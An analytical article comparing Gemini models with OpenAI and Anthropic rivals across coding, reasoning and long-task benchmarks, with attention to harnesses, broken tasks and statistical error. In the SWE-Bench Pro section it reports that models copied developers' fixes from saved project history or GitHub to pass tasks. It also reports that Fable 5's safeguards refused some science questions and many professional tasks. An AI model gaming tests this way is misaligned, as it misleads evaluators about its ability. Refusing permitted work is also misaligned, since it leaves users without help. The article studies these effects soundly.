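The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, which varies between models. At the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new Pro would have had to write 100,000 tokens instead of 20,000 to cost as much as Sol in the example. A model that reasons at great length could write that many, but a fivefold difference would be extreme.

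Sol and Fable 5 show that list prices can be a poor guide to actual costs. In the example, Sol is 47% cheaper than Fable 5. It also cost roughly half as much in the tests that make up the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But on the firm's index for coding agents it was only about a third cheaper, even though it wrote less than half as many tokens, according to OpenAI. Sol probably read more text than Fable 5 in those tasks or had smaller discounts for text it had already processed.

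On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of one of the smaller GPT-5.6 models, apparently Terra, to $2 and $12, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic later priced Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, a fifth less than Opus 4.8.

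## Google's models against rivals in coding

Programmers use AI models for different jobs, and a model can trail its rivals in one while leading in another. One job is to complete a task in a computer terminal, where the model runs a series of commands, basing each on the output of the ones before. Another is to change a large existing program without breaking it. A third is to produce a web page or drawing that looks good. Horsey did not say which of these he meant.

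FutureSearch's median forecast for Gemini 3.5 Pro on Terminal-Bench was 81.5%. The closest substitutes for a real result are the scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Google models that people could test. They show how far Google was behind its rivals before Gemini 3.5 Pro.

### Work in a terminal

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, ranging from system administration to training small AI models. For each, the model gets written instructions, an isolated computer and a time limit. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the results page of an independent testing firm, includes a sample task in which the model has to train a text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews, using a tool called fastText. The finished classifier must be smaller than 150 megabytes, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on unseen reviews, and be saved under a given filename.

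A model would typically look at the data, write a training script, run it, and check the size and accuracy of the resulting classifier. If the file is too big, the model has to shrink it without losing too much accuracy. The model gets credit only if its work passes every automatic test, so an excellent classifier of 151 megabytes scores zero for being too big.

The Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1 on 6 May after repairing 28 of the tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine depended on outside software or data that had changed since the team built the test. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one task's instructions called for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required Spark SQL. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.1 points higher in Claude Code after the repairs, so a score from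 version 2.0 is a poor guide to version 2.1.

The table below gives Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for models that the public could use by July. Terminus 2 is the test's default harness, which can run any model. Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI are the developers' own coding tools. The official figures are from an early version of the leaderboard. The developers' figures are from Google DeepMind in May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI in July.

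| Model | Terminus 2, official | Terminus 2, Vals AI | Maker's coding tool, official | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.8% | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | 74.2% | – | 76.2% (Terminus 2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 82.7% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 76.4% | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 85.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 80.5% | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 84.3% (mini-SWE-agent) |
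| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 85.8% | – | 88.8% |

In Terminus 2, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about two points below GPT-5.5 and slightly above Opus 4.8. Vals AI tested all three models and found the same order. Google was therefore roughly level with its rivals in terminal work just before Fable 5 came out, using only a Flash model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about eight points below GPT-5.5 on the official leaderboard.

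The models Horsey named were stronger than Flash. Fable 5 scored four to six points higher in Terminus 2, and Sol scored almost 12 points higher in Vals AI's runs. If Gemini 3.5 Pro had only matched Flash, it would have been behind both.

Fable 5's score also includes some work by Opus 4.8, which took over in 20.9% of the attempts (about 93 of 445) in Anthropic's own test. Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, scored 88.0%. Fable 5's 84.3% is the more useful figure for a customer choosing a product, but Mythos 5's score better measures what Anthropic could build.

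### Why GPT-5.5 has so many scores

Sources put GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at about 78%, 83%, 84% or 88%. The first two figures are from the official leaderboard, where the model scored 78.2% in Terminus 2 and about five points higher, 83.4%, in OpenAI's own Codex CLI.

Time limits may be part of the reason. A model that runs out of time gets no credit, even if it has worked out the solution, and Terminus 2 handles commands in a way that makes a model wait longer for them to finish. Anthropic found that, at one high effort setting, runs in Terminus 2 hit the time limit 2.7 times as often as runs in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness from Princeton.

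Anthropic switched to mini-SWE-agent for this reason and also tested GPT-5.5 in it, at OpenAI's "xhigh" effort setting, where the model scored 83%. Harbor, which maintains the official leaderboard, had got 81% with the same harness and effort setting. The two-point difference must come from the computers used for the tests or from chance.

The 84% figure is more precisely 84.3%, which FutureSearch attributes to the xhigh setting, citing Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's own table of 9 July gives 85.6%.

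The 88% score for GPT-5.5 is probably a mistake. It appears in R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), a chart from 26 June that credits the number to OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6. The chart lists GPT-5.5 at 88.0%, Mythos 5 at 84.3% and Fable 5 at 83.4%. Earlier that month, Anthropic had published 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 83.4% for GPT-5.5, so someone seems to have shifted the labels by one place. OpenAI's July table supports this, as it gives Mythos 5 88%. The mix-up would also explain why Fable 5's score is sometimes given as 83.4%.

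In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in Terminus 2 but only 57.3% in Codex, the tool in which it did best on the official leaderboard. A well-chosen harness can add a few points, but a 19-point drop seems more likely to come from a faulty set-up or a very different setting.

Excluding the 57% and 88% results, GPT-5.5's scores range from 76.4% to 85.6%, a difference of about nine points. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were about two points apart. Comparing Google's figure for Flash with OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 gives a gap of more than nine points, most of which comes from differences in how the companies ran the test.

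The harness even changes the order of two Google models. On the early leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro beat the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro by four points in Terminus 2 and lost to it by four in Gemini CLI. Scores can also change for no obvious reason. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reproduces a later version of the leaderboard, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro has dropped from about 70% to about 66% in both harnesses, while GPT-5.5 has hardly changed. This widens GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2 from eight points to 12.

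Then there is chance. For a model that solves 80% of 89 tasks, each attempted once, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 89) ≈ 0.042,

or about four percentage points. The official runs use five attempts at each task, which makes 445 attempts in all. If these were independent, the standard error would fall to 1.9 points, but a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so the real figure is somewhere in between.

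The two-point gap between Flash and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about six points with one attempt per task and about three with 445 independent attempts per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, especially as Vals AI also found a gap of almost six points.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has since become too easy to separate the best models well. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* now lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 91.4%, and Vals AI has replaced the test with Terminal-Bench 4.0.

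### Changes to a large program

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can add a feature to an existing program or fix a bug in it. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, built the tasks from the histories of real software projects. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. According to Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026), the original developers changed an average of 107 lines across four files per task.

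In an invented example, the developers of a to-do list program added due dates to its spreadsheet export. The model gets the program from before that change and a description of the new feature. It has to find the export code, work out how the program stores dates, and make the change. Hidden tests then check that the due dates appear in the spreadsheet and that everything that worked before still works.

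The developers published these scores for the public set:

| Model | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | Google, in its Antigravity harness |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.1% | Google, in its Antigravity harness |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | Anthropic |

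Google's Flash comes last here, 3.5 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but 14 behind Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 25 behind Anthropic's Fable 5. Chance affects these scores less than those on Terminal-Bench because this benchmark has eight times as many tasks. At a score of 55%, the standard error for a single run is 1.8 points.

The harness is a bigger problem, because each company chose its own. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, measured the effect in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, but CAIS got 54.7% with OpenAI's Codex harness and 50.5% with Terminus 2. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, dropped from 52.1% in Codex to 37.4% in Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus 2, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

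These differences can change which model wins. By the companies' own figures, GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by about four points, but when CAIS ran both in Terminus 2, Opus 4.6 won by six. Results also vary between shared harnesses. Scale AI, too, runs all models in one standard harness, and GPT-5.4 led by seven points there, according to Digital Applied. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.1% in Scale AI's harness, eight points lower than in Google's. The gap between Flash and GPT-5.5 is smaller than any of these swings. Fable 5's lead over the Google models is much larger.

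### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing the public set and estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken, as it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter checked each task's instructions, tests and failed attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents examined each task several times, running the tests and reading the code, before a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. In the second, five experienced software engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks that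 the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

OpenAI found four main kinds of fault, which are easy to picture with the to-do list:

- **Overly strict tests:** The hidden tests look for a function with a particular name, which the description never mentions. A working solution with another name fails.
- **Missing requirements:** The tests expect dates in a particular format, and the model has no reasonable way to find out which.
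- **Weak tests:** The tests check only that the spreadsheet has a column for due dates, so an empty column passes.
- **Misleading instructions:** The description asks for the dates in the third column, but the tests look for them in the last.

The first two faults can lower scores by making good models fail, while weak tests can raise them by letting bad solutions pass. Adding a fixed number of points therefore can't correct the published scores.

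It is possible to work out limits, though. Let g be the share of sound tasks that a model solved and h the share of broken tasks that it passed. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then

score = 0.7g + 0.3h.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2%. It solved 35% of the sound tasks if it passed every broken one, and 77% if it passed none. For GPT-5.5 the limits are 41% and 84%. The real figures are probably well inside these ranges, because no model is likely to pass all the broken tasks or none. But the ranges overlap so much that the four-point gap between the models is little evidence of which is better at this work.

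Fable 5 must have solved at least 71% of the sound tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have matched that only if Fable 5 had passed nearly all the broken tasks and Gemini nearly none. Fable 5 therefore probably still leads on the sound tasks, although the size of its lead is uncertain.

A score of 80% is also suspicious in itself. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%, so Fable 5 must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. A model may also have guessed an unstated requirement correctly, or reproduced the original code from its training data.

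CAIS found that in versions of the test with full terminal access, models could read the developers' fix in the project's saved history or look for it online. In its own runs, it hid the history and blocked the code-sharing site GitHub. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions this way.

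The findings of CAIS and Artificial Analysis give reasons to distrust the scores that are independent of OpenAI, which had a motive to discredit the test. Willison pointed out that OpenAI published its audit the day before it launched GPT-5.6, whose best model scored 64.6% against Fable 5's 80%. This may well explain the timing, but OpenAI had already published similar criticism of the test's predecessor in February.

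Other tests on real codebases suggest that Google trailed its rivals by more than SWE-Bench Pro implies. In OpenAI's July table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11.8% on DeepSWE, a test of long engineering jobs, while Opus 4.8 scored 59% and GPT-5.5 scored 67%. On the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.7 points, Opus 4.8 scored 72.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 76.4. OpenAI chose which results to print in a post advertising its own model, and it left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the coding table. Gemini's low DeepSWE score might also mean that it worked badly with the harness, but gaps of about 30 points or more are much wider than the harness effects that CAIS measured for leading models.

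These results are the best published support for Horsey's claim about coding. Even the older rivals, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, were well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at changing real programs. The results do not show how much of that gap Gemini 3.5 Pro had closed.

### Web pages and drawings

In July, leaks suggested that Gemini 3.5 Pro was strong in the third kind of coding. On 6 July an X user posted a screenshot, supposedly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. The task was to draw a minimalist card reader in SVG, seen at an angle. Gemini 3.5 Pro did better than Fable 5 at its "High" setting, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro曝200万Tokens上下文，前端部分AI测试赶超Claude Fable 5* (2026). The same user later shared two videos comparing web pages made by the two models and preferred Gemini's design.

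卜 collected similar reports from developers on X, who praised the model's colours and layouts and said it could produce a complete, well-organised page from a one-sentence request. One developer got a drawing that closely resembled Logan Kilpatrick, whom 卜 describes as a head of Gemini. People began to say that Gemini was "mogging" its rivals (slang for completely outclassing them) at front-end work, which means building the part of a program that users see.

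Yet the leakers themselves put Gemini 3.5 Pro behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on the hardest agentic tasks and on changes to whole codebases. Both claims can be true because the tasks have little in common. To draw a card reader, a model writes one short file from scratch, with no existing code to understand or break. A viewer may not notice a slightly misplaced line, or may even like it.

In the to-do list program, the model first has to find the right files among hundreds. A small mistake in handling dates can break a calendar or a reminder elsewhere in the program, and the model fails the whole task if it fails a single test. Being good at choosing colours doesn't help with any of this. A company could also improve one skill without the other, for example by training a model on many pages that people had rated for their looks.

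Both claims may be true, but the screenshot is very weak evidence for the first. If the two models were equally good at drawing, Gemini would still win a single comparison half the time. A run of wins would be stronger evidence, because two equal models would produce ten Gemini wins in a row only once in 1,024 tries.

Selection makes the screenshot weaker still. Suppose Gemini 3.5 Pro was clearly worse than Fable 5 at drawing and won only 30% of comparisons. A fan who tried ten different drawings would still see at least one Gemini win with a probability of

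1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97,

and could post that one. If Gemini was better and won 60% of the time, the probability would be above 99.9%. The fan would almost certainly have a winning picture to show in either case, so the picture barely helps to tell the two cases apart.

A fair test would fix the list of drawings in advance, hide the models' names and count every vote. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error of Gemini's share of wins would be about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model that wins 65% of the time from one that wins half. The result would still apply only to drawings, and finding out whether Gemini 3.5 Pro could change a large program would require a separate test on that task.

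## Google's models against rivals in reasoning and long tasks

Horsey listed "Reasoning and Task Management" as a single weakness of Gemini 3.5 Pro, but solving a hard problem and finishing a long task are different abilities. Many long tasks have no hard steps, but a model that can solve a difficult maths problem in one answer may still fail at an office job because it loses track of a file halfway through.

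The scores that Google DeepMind published in May show how far apart the two can be:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard questions | 40.2% | 44.4% | 46.9% | 41.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 72.1% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| GDPval-AA | Office work | 1656 | 1314 | 1753 | 1769 |
| Finance Agent v2 | Financial analysis | 57.9% | 43.0% | 51.5% | 51.8% |
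| MCP Atlas | Jobs using many software tools | 83.6% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 75.3% |

Flash beat the older Pro model on everything that takes many steps. Outside coding, Google's table gives scores for both models in 11 rows, and Flash led in eight. Pro led on the hard questions, the puzzles, and a test of finding particular passages in a long text, where it scored 84.9% and Flash 77.3%.

### Hard problems

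Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions on mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, each with a definite answer. A model's score is the percentage it gets right, and with so many questions the standard error is about one percentage point per model. Flash scored 4.2 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. That gap is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.5 points below Opus 4.7 but three points above GPT-5.5, so Google was not clearly behind in reasoning.

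The exam also tests knowledge. Artificial Analysis classes half the questions in its newer 1,000-question version as reasoning and half as knowledge. Larger models tend to know more facts. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong guesses, Flash scored 23 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. Some of Flash's deficit on the exam may come from missing facts rather than weaker reasoning.

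ARC-AGI-2 requires almost no knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be, for example, that every red shape slides down until it hits something. The model then applies the rule to a new grid. According to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran the models itself on puzzles it does not publish. The companies therefore could not gain points through their own set-ups.

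This set has only 120 puzzles, so the standard error of the difference between Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro is more than five points, and their five-point gap could easily be chance. Still, the 3.5 generation had not improved on the best model Google already sold on either test. It had improved on the previous Flash, which scored 33.7% on the exam and 33.6% on the puzzles. In June, outsiders couldn't tell whether a larger 3.5 model would beat the older Pro.

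### Deep Think

On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about eight points. Google could close that gap with Deep Think, a mode that uses much more computation for each answer and scored 84.6% according to FutureSearch. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0% on the ARC Prize leaderboard, while Google's table lists it at 84.6%, the same as Deep Think. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, but the two were about level either way.

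So whether Google was behind on these puzzles depends on which mode is compared with rivals. Deep Think is the right mode for judging the best answer Google could produce, but it is less relevant to most customers because it cost about 14 times as much per puzzle as ordinary 3.1 Pro and Google sold it only with its Ultra subscription, at up to $250 a month.

Any early testers of Gemini 3.5 Pro probably used the ordinary mode, since Google tends to hold Deep Think back for extra safety review. FutureSearch expected the new Pro to come close to the best models when using Deep Think and to drop "a tier" without it. A tester could therefore have correctly found the ordinary mode weak at reasoning in June, and Google could later have published an accurate Deep Think score as good as its rivals'.

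### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on hard problems

There is good evidence that Google's models trailed Fable 5 in reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release on 9 June and reported a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam. The next-best model, Opus 4.8, scored more than seven points lower, so every Google model was at least that far behind.

Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the exam questions in that test, after Fable 5's safeguards had flagged them. If Fable 5 solved a share f of the questions it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 solved a share o of the rest, then

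0.91f + 0.09o = 0.53.

Fable 5's own share was 48% if Opus 4.8 got all its questions right, and 58% if it got none right. Even the lower figure is higher than any other model's overall score.

Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5 is higher, at 57.8%, according to Vellum, a company that sells tools for building with AI. R&D World (2026) lists Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, at 59.0%. Both figures are for models without tools. GPT-5.5 scores 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them, so comparing one company's score with tools to another's without them can produce a gap of about 11 points even if the two models perform equally well under the same conditions.

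*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 had no official ARC-AGI-2 result because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize declined to expose its private puzzles on those terms. The article also describes how Fable 5's safeguards, which led it to refuse some science questions, could affect its scores. The testing firm Vals AI gave Fable 5 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, the second-highest score, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Without the fallback to Opus 4.8, Gemini would have been a better choice than Fable 5 for a biologist.

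OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June concentrated on coding, biology and cybersecurity. The fuller table that OpenAI published on 9 July leaves out both Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, but it includes three other tests of hard problems:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3 | 89% | 85.3% | 59.6% |
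| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.78% | 0.43% | 0.42% |

Sol leads Gemini on GPQA Diamond by less than one question out of 198. All the leading models now score above 90% on that test, so it no longer separates them. The gap is much larger on FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 30 points less than Sol and about 26 less than GPT-5.5, which was already public in June. This is the strongest support for Horsey's claim that Google trailed OpenAI in reasoning, although OpenAI chose which tests to report.

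ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. People reliably score above 90%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Sol did far better than Gemini but still failed at nearly everything, and GPT-5.5 did no better than Gemini. The set-up also affects the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI later scored higher with its newest interface and two extra settings. ARC Prize's co-founder, François Chollet, accepted such general settings as long as they were available to all users and not developed for the test.

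### Long tasks

GDPval-AA measures how well models do office work. Its 220 tasks, which OpenAI developed with experienced professionals, come from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives an example in which the model is the sound technician for a touring band. The model has to produce a one-page stage plan as a PDF, with icons for the microphones, amplifiers and monitors of five musicians. The instructions are full of details that are easy to miss, such as that the drummer sings but doesn't use in-ear monitors and that the bass player also plays the accordion.

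Each model gets a computer and web access. In the version used in early June, each model had up to 100 turns to finish. An AI judge then compares two models' submissions with the models' names hidden. Artificial Analysis turns the results of many comparisons into Elo ratings, counting a tie as half a win.

The firm calculates these ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same mathematical form as Elo. On the customary Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a model with rating A should score

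1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

against a model with rating B. If Artificial Analysis uses that scale, the 342-point gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro means that Flash should win about 88% of their comparisons. The same calculation gives these results for other models against Flash, using ratings from 3 June in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* and, for Fable 5, from 9 June in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026):

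| Model | Rating | Expected share of wins against Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1932 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 1324 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1314 | 12% |

Flash was clearly behind its rivals, since even its 113-point gap with GPT-5.5 is well outside the error ranges of about 30 points on each rating. But a customer who gave Flash and GPT-5.5 the same job would still have preferred Flash's work about a third of the time, compared with about one time in 15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro against GPT-5.5.

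Deep Think made almost no difference here, although it had brought Google level with GPT-5.5 on the puzzles. Flash's rating was also almost the same at medium reasoning effort (1659) and high (1656). Thinking longer about each answer helps little if the model overlooks an instruction or never opens the finished PDF to check it.

On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with a second version that set human performance at 1000, used several AI judges and raised the limit to 250 turns. Ratings from the two versions are not comparable. In OpenAI's table of 9 July, which uses the new version, Fable 5 scores 1760, Sol 1748, GPT-5.5 1494, Flash 1349 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 962. On this scale, Sol and Fable 5 should each beat Flash about 91% of the time. Fable 5's lead over Flash grew from 276 points in the first version to 411 in the second. Flash might perform worse on longer work, but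 the judges changed at the same time as the turn limit, so the cause is uncertain.

Google did much better on other tests of long tasks. In May, Flash came first on APEX-Agents-AA, which uses work from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It scored 47.1%, more than nine points ahead of second-placed GPT-5.5. Flash also beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on Finance Agent v2 and MCP Atlas, for which Google took the scores from outside leaderboards. These results predate the release of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

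The scoring may explain why Flash could win on APEX-Agents-AA and lose on GDPval-AA. In APEX-Agents-AA, a model passes a task only if it meets every item on a checklist, so a poorly laid out memo with the right figures passes. In GDPval-AA, the same memo can lose to one that is equally correct and better laid out. The grader may matter too. According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis uses Gemini 3 Flash, the model on which Google based 3.5 Flash, to check the APEX-Agents-AA work. A checklist leaves less room for bias towards a related model than a general comparison does, but it doesn't rule out that bias.

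Fable 5 also did not win every long test. In OpenAI's table of results for Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work in 55 fields, Sol scored 52.7%, GPT-5.5 46.9%, Opus 4.8 45.2% and Fable 5 40.5%. Google's only entry scored 32.1%. The test's evaluators reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked about 35% of the tasks. On the tasks it completed by itself, Fable 5 passed 22.8% by the evaluators' stricter measure, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%.

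### How far Gemini 3.5 Pro had to go

Horsey's claims about reasoning and long tasks both fit the scores of Google's available models when compared with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They fit less well when the comparison is with the models on sale when Google released Flash in May. GPT-5.5 scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam and below Flash on several long tasks.

The claim about reasoning was also the safer guess about Gemini 3.5 Pro. The model would have had to beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by more than 13 points on Humanity's Last Exam to match Anthropic's figure for Fable 5. Google had gained about seven points between Gemini 3 Pro in November and 3.1 Pro in February. On 18 June, FutureSearch forecast a score of 49.9%, with an 80% range of 46% to 55%, so even the top of the range was below Fable 5's score.

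In long tasks, Google was improving much faster. On the first version of GDPval-AA, Flash had just gained 452 points over its predecessor, released in December, and Gemini 3.5 Pro would have needed 276 points more than Flash to match Fable 5. Artificial Analysis noted in May that such work had historically been a relative weakness of Gemini models, but by June the evidence that it still was came mostly from the record of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

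## How observers judged Google's position in June and July 2026

In the weeks after the leak, several people who followed the industry closely gave their own verdicts on Google. Most of them judged the company rather than a single model. To get from "this model scores lower" to "Google is falling behind", one has to accept four further claims:

- The tests measure something that matters, and the models took them under similar conditions.
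- The tested model is about as good as anything Google can build.
- The gap is growing, since a company can be behind and catching up.
- A company's position depends mainly on its best model, and much less on price, speed or the number of users.

Published scores were fairly good evidence of a gap in coding and advanced mathematics. The other claims were harder to settle in June because Google had not yet released its next flagship model.

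### What the June verdicts rested on

Ethan Mollick, the business professor who later had early access to GPT-5.6, based his arguments on 6 and 18 June on the models people could use and how slowly Google released new Pro models, both of which anyone could check. The release dates support his argument. Between the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February and Mollick's second comment, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Google released 3.5 Flash but no new Pro model in that time.

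Four months was a normal wait for Google, but its rivals had become faster. The company had taken more than five months to go from the last version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and another three months to reach 3.1 Pro.

A company's products lag behind what it has already built. Google's staff were using Gemini 3.5 Pro in May, and OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 at about the same time. Google's unreleased models therefore help its case only if they were further ahead of its products than its rivals' unreleased models were of theirs, and outsiders had no way of knowing whether they were.

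On 19 June, the leaker synthwavedd quoted unnamed staff at Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini. The quotations are unverified. Staff could have known how good the model was, but a reader can't tell whether these people had worked on it or were typical of their colleagues.

A month later, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing* that investors and Google's own researchers increasingly saw the company as falling behind in AI coding, and that the delay was reinforcing this view. An investor who concludes that Google is behind because of the delay provides no evidence beyond the delay itself. A Google researcher might know more, such as how the model performed in internal tests.

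On 18 June, FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, judged DeepMind to be "six to nine months behind the AI frontier", at least in language models. Its main argument was that the reasoning and coding abilities Pichai had shown on stage in May were roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI had given paying users "earlier this year". Taken literally, that supports a gap of less than five months, because Pichai spoke less than five months into the year. Epoch AI's data provide a better argument for the estimate.

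### Turning points into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about forty benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the score to expect from a model at any level of the index. In its simplest form, such a curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))),

where C is the model's ECI, d is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is how steeply scores rise. A few points of ECI can therefore make a large difference on a benchmark near the model's level and almost none on one that is far too easy or too hard. The scale has two fixed points: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

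Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That makes it possible to convert a gap into time:

months = points × 12 / 14.

FutureSearch forecast an ECI of 160 for Gemini 3.5 Pro, one point below Fable 5. At about 26 days per point, that would have put the new model less than a month behind. The forecast's 80% range ran from 156 to 162, or from about four months behind Fable 5 to almost a month ahead.

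Yet the same article described DeepMind as six to nine months behind. That figure fits Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Google was actually selling. In Epoch AI's September data it has an ECI of 154.6 and Fable 5 has 162.5, so the gap is

7.9 × 12 / 14 ≈ 6.7 months.

Past scores on the index lead to nearly the same result. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed 154.6 in December 2025, six months before Fable 5 came out.

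The two answers differ because they describe different models. The 6.7-month figure is the gap between products, while the one-point figure is a forecast for a model that FutureSearch had not tested. The forecast also assumed that the new model would use Deep Think.

To reach the forecast score of 160, Google would have had to gain more than five points in one release. It had gained seven between the last Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but only one and a half between 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The forecast was therefore possible, but it required a gain closer to the one between generations than to Google's most recent one. It also assumed a release around 1 July, which Google missed. The frontier improves by more than a point a month while a finished model waits for release.

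These conversions are less exact than they look. Epoch AI gives 90% ranges of 152.5 to 157.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, the gap could be anywhere from about four to twelve points, or three to ten months. FutureSearch's range of six to nine months is narrower than the index can support.

Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results come in. In June, FutureSearch put Fable 5 at 161, but by September its score was 162.5. Comparing the June forecast of 160 with the September score gives a gap of two months instead of one, even though neither model changed.

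### Was the gap growing?

The September data can also show whether Google was falling further behind. The table compares Google's best model in the index with the best model from any other company on five dates.

| Date | Google's best | Best rival | Google's position in points | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 2.8 ahead | 2.4 ahead |
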